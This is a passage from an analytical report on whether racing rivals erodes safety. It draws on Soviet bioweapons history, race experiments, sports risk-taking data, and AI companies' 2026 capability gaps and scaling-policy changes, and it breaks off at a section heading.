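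Alibek joined the programme in 1975 as a newly qualified army doctor. A KGB officer told him that a treaty forbade biological weapons and that the United States had also signed it, but added, "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed it too. The meeting took five minutes, and Alibek and Handelman write that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

Sergei Popov, who worked at two Biopreparat institutes from 1976 to 1992, also says officials always told him that the United States had an offensive programme. "No one doubted it", he says in a 2000 interview reposted by the blogger jbmoore61 (2008) as *Interview with Serguei Popov*. He found the claim easy to believe because the Americans had some of the best scientists in the world.

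But some people had doubts, including Popov, who began to suspect the truth when he visited England in 1979. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The scientists had all attended compulsory KGB briefings, which taught that the Americans were developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. According to Zilinskas, some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

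Scientists who believed the briefings had little reason to think they were ahead. Alibek told Congress that the Soviet programme had been about five years behind the American one before overtaking it. His memoir uses the phrase "catch up" about the Soviet side, which did so with money from Mikhail Gorbachev's government after 1985. None of these witnesses describes the fear that Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to the Soviet biologists, that the United States would catch up with them.

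The Soviet biologists may have had China in mind as a rival, as well as the United States. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked how the army would have used the weapons, many of the scientists said that the target was China. None of them had a high enough security clearance to know the actual plans.

### Other reasons for taking part

Popov came to Biopreparat through Lev Sandakchiev, who had taught Popov's wife and later directed Vector, a virus institute in Siberia. Popov wanted to make artificial genes, an exciting new science, and he soon had a department of 50 or 60 people. He recalled that the institute drew people in "step by step" until they had no way back. Officials told staff with the lowest clearance that the work was civilian, and told those at the next level that it was purely defensive.

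Alibek had misgivings, and after about four months he asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the defence minister and request his son's transfer. The minister replied that the country could not spare him. Alibek and Handelman write that he first felt trapped, then proud and a little flattered. He also enjoyed laboratory work and was promoted repeatedly. A friend in the same group asked how doctors could do such a thing, but nobody in the group left.

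The new programme's promoters had their own motives. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989, heard about a memorandum that the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov sent to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik never read it, but friends at the Academy of Sciences told him that Ovchinnikov had described the military use of new biotechnology in it as vital to national defence.

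Several scientists interviewed for the 2012 history said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons, and that he wanted political influence and money to distribute to other scientists. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Zilinskas quotes a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov, though he isn't sure it is genuine: nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

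Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's biological weapons work. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought that nuclear weapons made his programme unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had only moved their programme into private companies and universities. Zilinskas is inferring this because the Soviet documents are still secret, but it fits what scientists heard at their briefings.

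The belief that the Americans were cheating could therefore help a biochemist get funding and a general defend his budget, and it gave a young doctor a reason to stop worrying about his oath. But it was not essential for keeping people at work. Popov stayed for 13 years after his visit to England made him suspicious.

### How far to trust the defectors

Popov and Alibek both told their stories after moving to the United States, where they had an obvious reason to say they had thought the Americans were making these weapons too. Their accounts agree with each other and with the interviews in the 2012 history, so officials very likely did say this. It is much harder to know how strongly the scientists believed it, or whether they would have acted differently if they had not.

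Alibek's accounts of his own change of mind differ. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview under his original name, he says that he strongly believed in the American programme until he saw the abandoned buildings in 1991, and resigned from the army within two weeks of reporting what he saw. But in his memoir he says his resignation letter had been in his superior's safe since the failed coup that August, four months before the trip. The visit may have settled the matter, but he was already thinking of leaving.

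Alibek is reliable on some facts but not others. Members of the British and American team that inspected Soviet sites in 1991 told a reviewer for The New York Review of Books that his book contains many inaccuracies but does not exaggerate the size of the programme. The book's first chapter describes a meeting about putting biological weapons on long-range missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, conclude that nobody ever completed or tested such a system.

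The 2012 history is also limited because it relies heavily on interviews with about a dozen former scientists. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons at all.

### Who knew that the Americans had stopped

Alibek came to think that the most senior Soviet officials had known all along that the American programme had ended. In his memoir he writes that "the fiction had been necessary to instill in us a sense of urgency". He reasons that Soviet intelligence was among the best in the world and had found no real evidence of an American programme. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known. But neither reports that an official admitted to inventing the threat.

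Some Soviet officials may have sincerely believed that the American programme had not ended, because the United States had deliberately misled them. In the late 1960s it began feeding the Soviet Union false information through double agents, who claimed after Nixon's announcement that a secret offensive programme continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists summarises their view that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

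It is unclear how much the deception mattered. It ended in mid-1971, so it could have influenced the decision to expand the programme but can't easily explain the pace of work in the 1980s. None of the available Politburo documents mentions it, and none of the former insiders whom historians have asked had heard of it.

Soviet officials were hiding their own programme inside civilian institutes, so they readily suspected the Americans of doing the same. When the Soviet health minister toured the former American facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement.

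The best evidence of deliberate deception comes from the end of the programme. Before Alibek's delegation left for the United States in December 1991, the head of Biopreparat, General Yuri Kalinin, told one member to come back with evidence of American weapons whatever he saw there. Alibek heard this from the member himself. Alibek also told Frontline that another general had threatened to fire any of his subordinates who found no evidence.

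The delegation looked hard for evidence of a weapons programme. One colonel tasted a suspicious powder, which turned out to be road salt, and another climbed a water tower to confirm what it was. Their report contained no evidence of a programme. According to Alibek and Handelman, Kalinin and a colleague then attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved the programme existed. The report went to the Kremlin, and the army recommended that offensive research continue. Alibek thinks Kalinin wanted to persuade the new Russian government that it still needed Biopreparat.

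The race models assume that each country has a single belief about the gap, even if that belief is wrong, as in the missile-gap example. But if Alibek is right, the leaders of the Soviet programme knew they had no rival, while the laboratory staff thought they had one. Fear of the Americans then could not have been why officials set the deadlines, but it could have made the staff more willing to accept them.

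The Soviet atomic project was nearly the opposite case. Stalin really was worried about the American bomb, while many of the people working on it for him mainly feared Beria, who ran the project.

### The Sverdlovsk release

The programme's worst known accident happened in the spring of 1979, when anthrax escaped from an army plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed people in the surrounding district. Alibek dates the release to Friday 30 March, while Western scientists who examined the cases put it a few days later. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly date it to April 1982 and give more than 100 deaths. The Soviet government eventually acknowledged 66 deaths, but a scientist who had worked at the plant told Alibek that there were 105.

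Alibek was in Siberia at the time and learned what had happened from people who had worked at the plant and officers who had directed the clean-up. In his account, a technician removed a clogged air filter at the end of a shift and left a note saying it needed replacing. The supervisor did not copy this into the logbook. The next shift saw nothing unusual in the log and started the machines. A worker noticed several hours later that the filter was missing.

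The plant was the busiest of its kind, with three shifts working around the clock. Alibek and Handelman describe the work as stressful and dangerous. They suggest the supervisor may have been overtired, but also say he was in a hurry to get home. Heavy production may have made the mistake more likely, but nobody chose to run the plant without a filter to save time, and the manager of the next shift stopped the machines as soon as he found out.

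None of these witnesses attributes the accident to competition with the United States. In Frontline's *Plague War*, Alibek speaks of it as negligence.

The army deliberately put such a plant in a city, but it made that choice in the late 1940s, when it took over a former infantry school there. The United States still had a biological weapons programme at the time. Zilinskas does not say whether officials considered a more remote site or were in a hurry.

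A conversation Alibek overheard in 1981 suggests that the army was less careful than Biopreparat. The new head of the army's programme was touring a Biopreparat building and joked about the amount of glass protecting such a small quantity of germs. He said the army didn't go through all that. A Party official replied that if it had, it might have avoided what happened at Sverdlovsk. Both organisations supposedly had the same American rival, so the rivalry can't explain why one took fewer precautions.

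Rivalry is a better explanation for the cover-up, because the plant violated the treaty and the truth would have caused an international crisis. Officials blamed contaminated meat, the KGB destroyed hospital records, and several black-market traders went to prison for selling the meat. Alibek thinks the secrecy also led to more deaths. The local Party boss apparently didn't understand the danger, and city workers washed roofs and sprayed roads, which Alibek believes stirred up the dust and infected more people. However, some of the later victims may have just taken a long time to fall ill.

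The army had lobbied to restart production at Sverdlovsk, but in 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ordered it to move production to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan. According to The New York Review of Books, the purpose was to get production away from large populations. Alibek says the reason was that the West was now watching Sverdlovsk. If he is right, American attention made the programme safer in this respect, because the best place to hide the factory was also far from a city.

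### Infections in the laboratories

Soviet laboratories had fatal accidents before the United States began to set up its own programme in the 1940s. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of an army institute, caught plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms and infected two other people, and all three died. In the early 1970s a smallpox outbreak killed several people near the Aral Sea, and Zilinskas traces it to an open-air weapons test. He doesn't attribute either accident to hurry or to competition with the Americans.

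Alibek himself fell ill in 1983 after dealing with a leak in his laboratory. He had told his colleagues to take antibiotics but forgot to take any. He treated himself at home and hid the illness because he feared his superiors in Moscow would accuse him of concealing how serious the leak had been. The episode did not involve the United States.

He later ran the new plant at Stepnogorsk, where there were one or two accidents every week. The New York Review of Books reports from his memoir that extreme pressure of work caused them, and that they seemed minor compared with the output. This is closer to the claim about favouring performance over safety, because a manager knew the pace was causing accidents and accepted them. But the account does not give the Americans as his reason.

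The pressure was also severe at Vector. When Alibek visited in 1987 and offered to get Sandakchiev whatever he needed, Sandakchiev asked for time. Alibek replied that time was the one thing he couldn't give. Sandakchiev insisted he would not sacrifice a single worker's health to a deadline.

Vector worked on smallpox, which could have spread around the world if it had escaped. An escape would have been much closer to a disaster in the models' sense than the release at Sverdlovsk, because it would have harmed every country. Alibek and Handelman write that safety was at first the biggest concern there. The managers vaccinated the smallpox staff and kept them in guarded dormitories, with only occasional leave to see their families. Some of this was for secrecy, but it also reduced the chance that an infected worker would carry the disease home.

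In April 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, who led a team at Vector studying the Marburg virus, injected himself with it when a technician bumped into him. He died within three weeks. He had not followed the safety rules that day, and Alibek wondered whether he had been in too much of a hurry, but also thought the state shared the blame. Sandakchiev had constantly complained about the "inhuman pace" of the work, and none of Ustinov's colleagues could stop working while he was dying.

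The managers had also let the Marburg research start before Vector had any of the antiserum that might treat an infection. This is the most specific safety decision in the biologists' testimony, since the obvious alternative was to wait for the antiserum. Moscow's emergency supply reached Siberia nearly two days after Ustinov was infected and did not save him. Nobody knows whether immediate treatment would have helped.

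Alibek told Congress that the old American programme had insisted on a vaccine or treatment for every disease its researchers studied. The Soviet programme preferred diseases that nobody could prevent or cure, because they made better weapons. So the antiserum may have been missing as much because the army wanted incurable diseases as because it wanted weapons quickly. But Alibek was speaking to his American hosts, and may have made their programme sound more careful than it was.

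Alibek's writings contain both halves of the argument that Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to the Soviet biologists, but he never connects them. He says that the story about the Americans created urgency, and that the pace of work at Vector was partly to blame for Ustinov's death. When he describes the pressure at Vector, he mentions Gorbachev's five-year plan, demands from Moscow and his own wish to prove himself as a new senior manager. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books asked what all the pressure had been for and found no answer in the book.

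## What experiments and sporting contests show about being behind

Experimenters can run the same race hundreds of times, and sports records show in detail what competitors do when they are ahead, behind or closely followed. Historical cases can't be repeated this way, so we can't test whether Vector would have waited for its antiserum if the Soviet biological weapons programme had had no American rival. Experiments and sporting contests give some support to the idea that competitors gamble more when they are a little behind. They provide less evidence about safety, because in most of them a gambler who fails loses a prize and nobody is hurt.

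### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the experiment closest to the race models. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so players did not know how much time was left to catch up.

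The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

For example, suppose the maximum is 60 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who chooses Unsafe five times finishes with 11.5 steps and beats a rival who chooses it three times and finishes with 10.5. The winner has a one in three chance of losing everything, while the loser faces no risk and keeps the small payments both players earn each round. Unsafe paid 1.4 points a round more than Safe, whatever the rival did.

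Both companies in the experiment had the same capability, so the player in the lead was always the one who had chosen Unsafe more often. But in the models, the capability gap exists before anyone takes a risk.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round onwards.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups.

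Members of the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. But the researchers recruited this group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

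The behaviour of the 90 per cent group is hard to explain as self-interest. Two players who always chose Safe would expect to earn 59 points (£1.18) each, compared with 6.8 points (about 14p) each if both always chose Unsafe.

### What predicted an unsafe choice

After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis can find real effects, but it also finds more accidental ones because it considers so many possible patterns.

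The rival's last move was the strongest predictor in the main regressions, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the fullest version. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both chose Safe would have had about a 65 per cent chance if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead.

The effect of being ahead or behind depended on what had happened in the previous round. The table applies the regression's estimates to a player who would choose Unsafe half the time if the players were level.

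| Choices in the last round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only if their own last move had been Safe, and the effect was very small unless the rival had also chosen Safe. The coefficient for being a step ahead after a round in which both chose Safe is −0.296 (p = 0.048). If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the coefficient rises by 0.466 (p = 0.011) and becomes positive, so players who had just chosen Unsafe were somewhat more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. Players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, so most decisions did not follow a round in which both had chosen Safe.

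Even the effect in the top row is fragile. If the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round, the p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.113. In simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position, leaders choose Unsafe slightly more often than laggards, but the difference is not significant.

The researchers also ran the type of regression they had originally planned, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to choose Unsafe than others. In this regression, the coefficient for position has a p-value of 0.064, and the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282, with a p-value of 0.057. The best predictor is the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

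Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this. Each Unsafe choice is worth an extra half step, so whoever makes more of them wins.

### Whether falling behind was the cause

This evidence does not fully support the experiment's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. A player who chooses Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe loses half a step, so fear of falling behind might partly explain the response to the rival's last move. However, the response was at least as strong among players who had also chosen Unsafe and so had lost no ground. The regression estimates imply that a rival's Unsafe move would raise such a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 73 per cent. This looks more like copying a rival than trying to catch up.

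Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players use one of four simple strategies. Two of these never change, and the other two copy the rival's last move. None of them depends on who is ahead. The model still reproduces the broad differences between the three groups, though the version that fits best includes a lot of random behaviour.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round without danger. But for a player sure to win a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, one more Unsafe choice would add 10 percentage points to the risk of losing about 110 points. The weakest teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are careless for a similar reason, since they probably won't build the technology.

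All players in this experiment started level and created the gap themselves, so cautious players tended to be the ones behind. To test whether being behind causes unsafe choices, the experimenters would have had to put some players behind at random. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

The winner also bore the whole loss from a setback, whereas in most of the race models a disaster harms the rival too. People might be more careful if a setback would also ruin someone else, or less careful if they could pass some of the loss on to a stranger.

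### Spending and gambling in the laboratory

Economists have also tested patent races in the laboratory, but the players choose how much to invest and have no safety to give up. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows. The model predicted behaviour poorly. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind, and the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Followers did not drop out as the gap widened, so the race did not become a monopoly.

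A newer experiment, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found something closer to the theory. The experimenters assigned players to start ahead of, behind or level with their rivals. Tied players put in the most effort on average, then leaders, then followers. If followers in a real race behaved this way, they would be more likely to slacken than to cut corners to keep up.

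Other experiments let players choose how much risk to take. In Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), two contestants chose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one, and one of them could start with a lead. Theory predicts that their choices depend on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together, and the players mostly behaved as predicted.

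A simple example shows why the second factor matters. Suppose the laggard is one point behind, the safe strategy changes nothing, and the risky strategy adds or subtracts two points depending on a coin toss. If the laggard gambles and the leader plays safe, each wins half the time. If both gamble and the same coin decides both results, the leader always wins. If they use separate coins, the leader wins three times in four. A leader can therefore have a good reason to copy a laggard's gamble, especially when both are betting on the same uncertain method, as two countries trying the same untested bomb design would be.

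People also take risks in contests when they have nothing to gain. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 per cent of players followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Players took significantly less risk when the experimenters reduced the number of contestants or stopped telling them after each round what the winners had done. Like the players who followed a rival's Unsafe move, these players seem to have learned from what their competitors did, even though it was a bad example.

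### Weightlifters who are behind

Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. A heavier weight earns a better score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used these announcements to measure risk-taking separately from success in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*. Their data cover 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition, so the results do not simply reflect differences in strength between athletes.

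Athletes took more risk as they dropped from first place to sixth, and then less as they dropped further. In sixth place an athlete announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler estimation method gives about 0.9 kilograms. Announcements returned to the leader's level somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth place. Genakos and Pagliero think they fell after sixth place because catching up becomes less likely further down the ranking.

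The athletes also responded to the prizes. Risk-taking rose most between first and second place and between third and fourth, the first place without a medal. But the gambles were small. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra 1.8 kilograms attempted by a lifter in sixth place lowered it by only about two points.

These figures compare everyone with the athlete in first place, so they can't show whether laggards were bold or leaders were cautious. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) analyse a contest between fund managers in which everyone begins by taking as much risk as possible, and only a manager who gets far enough ahead has reason to stop. In a race like that, laggards would also take more risk than leaders, even though falling behind had not made anyone less careful.

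Some contests show no such contrast. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professional football teams that play each other twice. The later version, *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, reports that the results did not support the prediction that a team that loses the first match will gamble in the second because it has nothing to lose.

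### A rival close behind

Being behind and being closely followed are different kinds of pressure, and a competitor in the middle of a ranking can feel both. Genakos and Pagliero separated them using the distances to the athletes ranked just above and just below. They counted a rival as far away only if the gap was among the largest 5 per cent.

| | Close rival behind | Distant rival behind |
|---|---|---|
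| **Close rival ahead** | Baseline (90% of cases) | 1.2 kg heavier |
| **Distant rival ahead** | 1.2 kg lighter | No significant difference |

Lifters responded to a close rival ahead by taking more risk and to one behind by taking less. The caution makes sense, because a lifter who has little chance of moving up but could easily be overtaken does best to attempt a weight they are likely to lift.

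*Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) found a different pattern in crashes in NASCAR, the main American stock-car championship. Drivers crashed more often when more competitors were close enough behind in the standings to overtake them, and these pursuers had a stronger effect than rivals within reach ahead. A crash endangers the driver and others, so it is closer to a loss of safety than a failed lift is. But it is weaker evidence that the driver chose to take a risk, because drivers also crash when somebody else makes a mistake.

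Bench pressers, too, took more risk, attempting heavier weights when the rival just below threatened to overtake them and when they had a chance of overtaking the rival just above. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found this in more than 260,000 entries in official competitions, which are amateur events without prize money. Lifters defending their place were slightly more likely to succeed, while those trying to move up were less likely to.

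The weightlifting and bench-press results probably conflict because the studies measured different things. Genakos and Pagliero looked at the gap in scores so far, while Nishihata and Otani looked at cases where the rival below had already announced a weight that would put him ahead if he lifted it. A bench presser facing such a rival can be sure of staying ahead only by lifting even more, so a cautious attempt doesn't protect him. A pursuer therefore seems to make a leader more careful if the leader can keep the lead by avoiding mistakes, and less careful if the leader has to go faster or lift more to keep it. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits the second case, because its leader can stay ahead of a close rival only by cutting safety.

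Accidents in motor racing also depend on the stakes. From 2004, NASCAR ended its season with a set of races called the Chase. Only the top drivers could win the title, though the others still raced. Wood, O’Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, found more accidents in these races. In the weeks before the Chase, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the number of points did.

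Formula One drivers of similar status and age collide especially often, according to management scholar Henrich Greve's summary of research by Piezunka and colleagues. Collisions are also especially common when these drivers are high in the rankings and the season is nearly over. The pattern appeared only in good weather, apparently because drivers on an already dangerous track paid more attention to the danger and less to each other.

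Risk-taking can also depend on who the opponent is. In American football, a team on its last attempt to advance can kick the ball away or gamble on keeping it. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) shows from National Football League records that teams take more risks against traditional rivals than against other opponents. In a laboratory experiment with face-to-face competition, rivalry also increased risk-taking, partly by making people more physically excited and partly by turning their attention to what they could gain. In the models, competitors also take more risks when enmity is high, but they do so because they have calculated that losing would be worse. Some people in the laboratory may have taken more risks simply because they were excited.

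### Role-playing an AI race

Some researchers have tried to make the setting more realistic by having people act out a race between governments and companies. In the best-known example, a game called Intelligence Rising, teams representing states and AI companies decide what to develop and how to deal with each other over several imagined years. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (*Futures*, 2025) drew on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. They reported that racing made the imagined world less stable and that avoiding a catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but these were often fragile.

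Unlike a choice between two buttons, a role-play can include spying, bargaining and mistrust between a government and its companies. But it can't isolate the effect of the gap, because many things change from one game to the next. The facilitators decide what happens when players take a risk, so the outcome partly reflects their views about how dangerous a race is. Players who know the exercise is about AI risk may try harder to cooperate, or race more recklessly because it makes a better game.

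### From small stakes to states

A player with £2 at stake faces far smaller stakes than a government with a weapons programme, but the sports data give some idea of whether larger prizes change how people respond to rivals. Genakos and Pagliero found that weightlifters announced heavier weights at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, especially when they ranked low. Their chance of completing a given lift was about 13 percentage points lower at the bigger events, or about 9 points lower when the comparison included only athletes who entered both kinds of event in the same year. Nishihata and Otani's bench pressers responded to their rivals with no money at stake. So the response to rank does not seem to depend on the stakes being small.

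A bigger prize does not make failure more dangerous, though. An Olympic weightlifter who fails loses at most a medal, but a state that cuts safety might lose a city. The Formula One drivers stopped colliding with their rivals in bad weather, which is slight evidence that people take more care when the physical danger is obvious. The dangers in weapons programmes were often much less obvious, as with the fallout from Castle Bravo.

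States also make decisions differently from players in an experiment. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had two minutes for each move and nobody to consult. Compton checked Fermi's calculations himself before building a reactor in Chicago. A group with time and expertise might correct an impulse to copy a reckless rival, but it might also find better arguments for copying one.

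In all the laboratory experiments described here, people gambled with their own earnings. At Mayak, the managers who kept the reactor supplied with fuel exposed mostly other people to the radiation, and the villagers along the Techa River had no say. An experiment in which one player chose the speed and another suffered the setback would be a better guide to that kind of programme.

Fernández Domingos and Han's players also knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were after every round. Compton in 1942 and the American missile analysts of the late 1950s could only estimate the gap, and their estimates turned out to be badly wrong. Experimenters could imitate this by telling players that a rival was ahead when the two were really level, or by hiding the rival's progress and asking players to guess it, but none of these experiments did either.

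## What AI developers and governments say and do about their lead

In 1942 Compton could only guess how far Germany had got. AI developers know more about their rivals, because anyone can test a released model. Unreleased models are harder to judge, and testers disagree about the size of the gaps even between released ones.

### How large the gaps were in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In its data up to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 between 156 and 157, and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152. OpenAI had taken eight and a half months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that pace Google and Anthropic were about three months behind. The scores are uncertain by several points,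 and even the order of the top three could be wrong. By June, an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in front, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

Most measurements of the gap compare closed models, which people can use only through a service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is roughly a comparison between the United States and China, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But Epoch AI's data also includes closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and open-weight American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

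The table gives figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It also includes an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Who measured | Date | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
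| AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Judging photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because open-weight models are further behind in some skills than in others, and partly because of the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

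Gaps in months can also hide how far ahead the leader is now. The usual method counts the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. On Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, so the gap was 3.4 months. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The capability gap in the race models leaves out what each side spends on safety, so none of these figures measures it exactly. A test score measures a finished product, so it also reflects the time and computing power the company chose to spend on safety. If a company holds back a strong model for more checks, it looks further behind than it is.

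### Promises that depend on competitors

Several AI companies publish frameworks that describe dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards each would require. Some of these frameworks also explain what the company will do if its competitors are less careful.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

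A company could want such a clause without caring who wins. If people can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, refusing to help them prevents less harm. The same is true in the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model where either side can cause a disaster. But a company could also use the clause to keep its customers, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which motive it had.

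Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not meet its own safety requirements in time (quoted in PC Gamer). The third version, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

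Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

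This is clearer evidence that fear of rivals weakened a safety commitment than anything in the Manhattan Project or the Soviet programmes, because Anthropic gave that reason at the time. But the rival it describes is partly hypothetical. Anthropic writes that a situation where careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them "has not yet arisen", but looks likely enough to prepare for.

With RSP v3.0, Anthropic also withdrew a promise, which is different from accepting a hazard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The change will matter most if one of its models becomes too dangerous to continue with while a rival is close behind, because Anthropic would then have to decide under pressure whether to stop, which the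 old policy would have required.

Under the new policy, a rival's safety measures can also make Anthropic more careful. The company promises to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Anthropic's argument would be weaker if one laboratory could make the world much safer by stopping alone. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one of three laboratories cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to it from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the improvement the model predicts if all three follow the same rule. But the laboratories in this example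 all devote the same share of their computing power to safety, whereas Anthropic is worried about rivals that are less careful than it is.

### What officials and executives say about staying ahead

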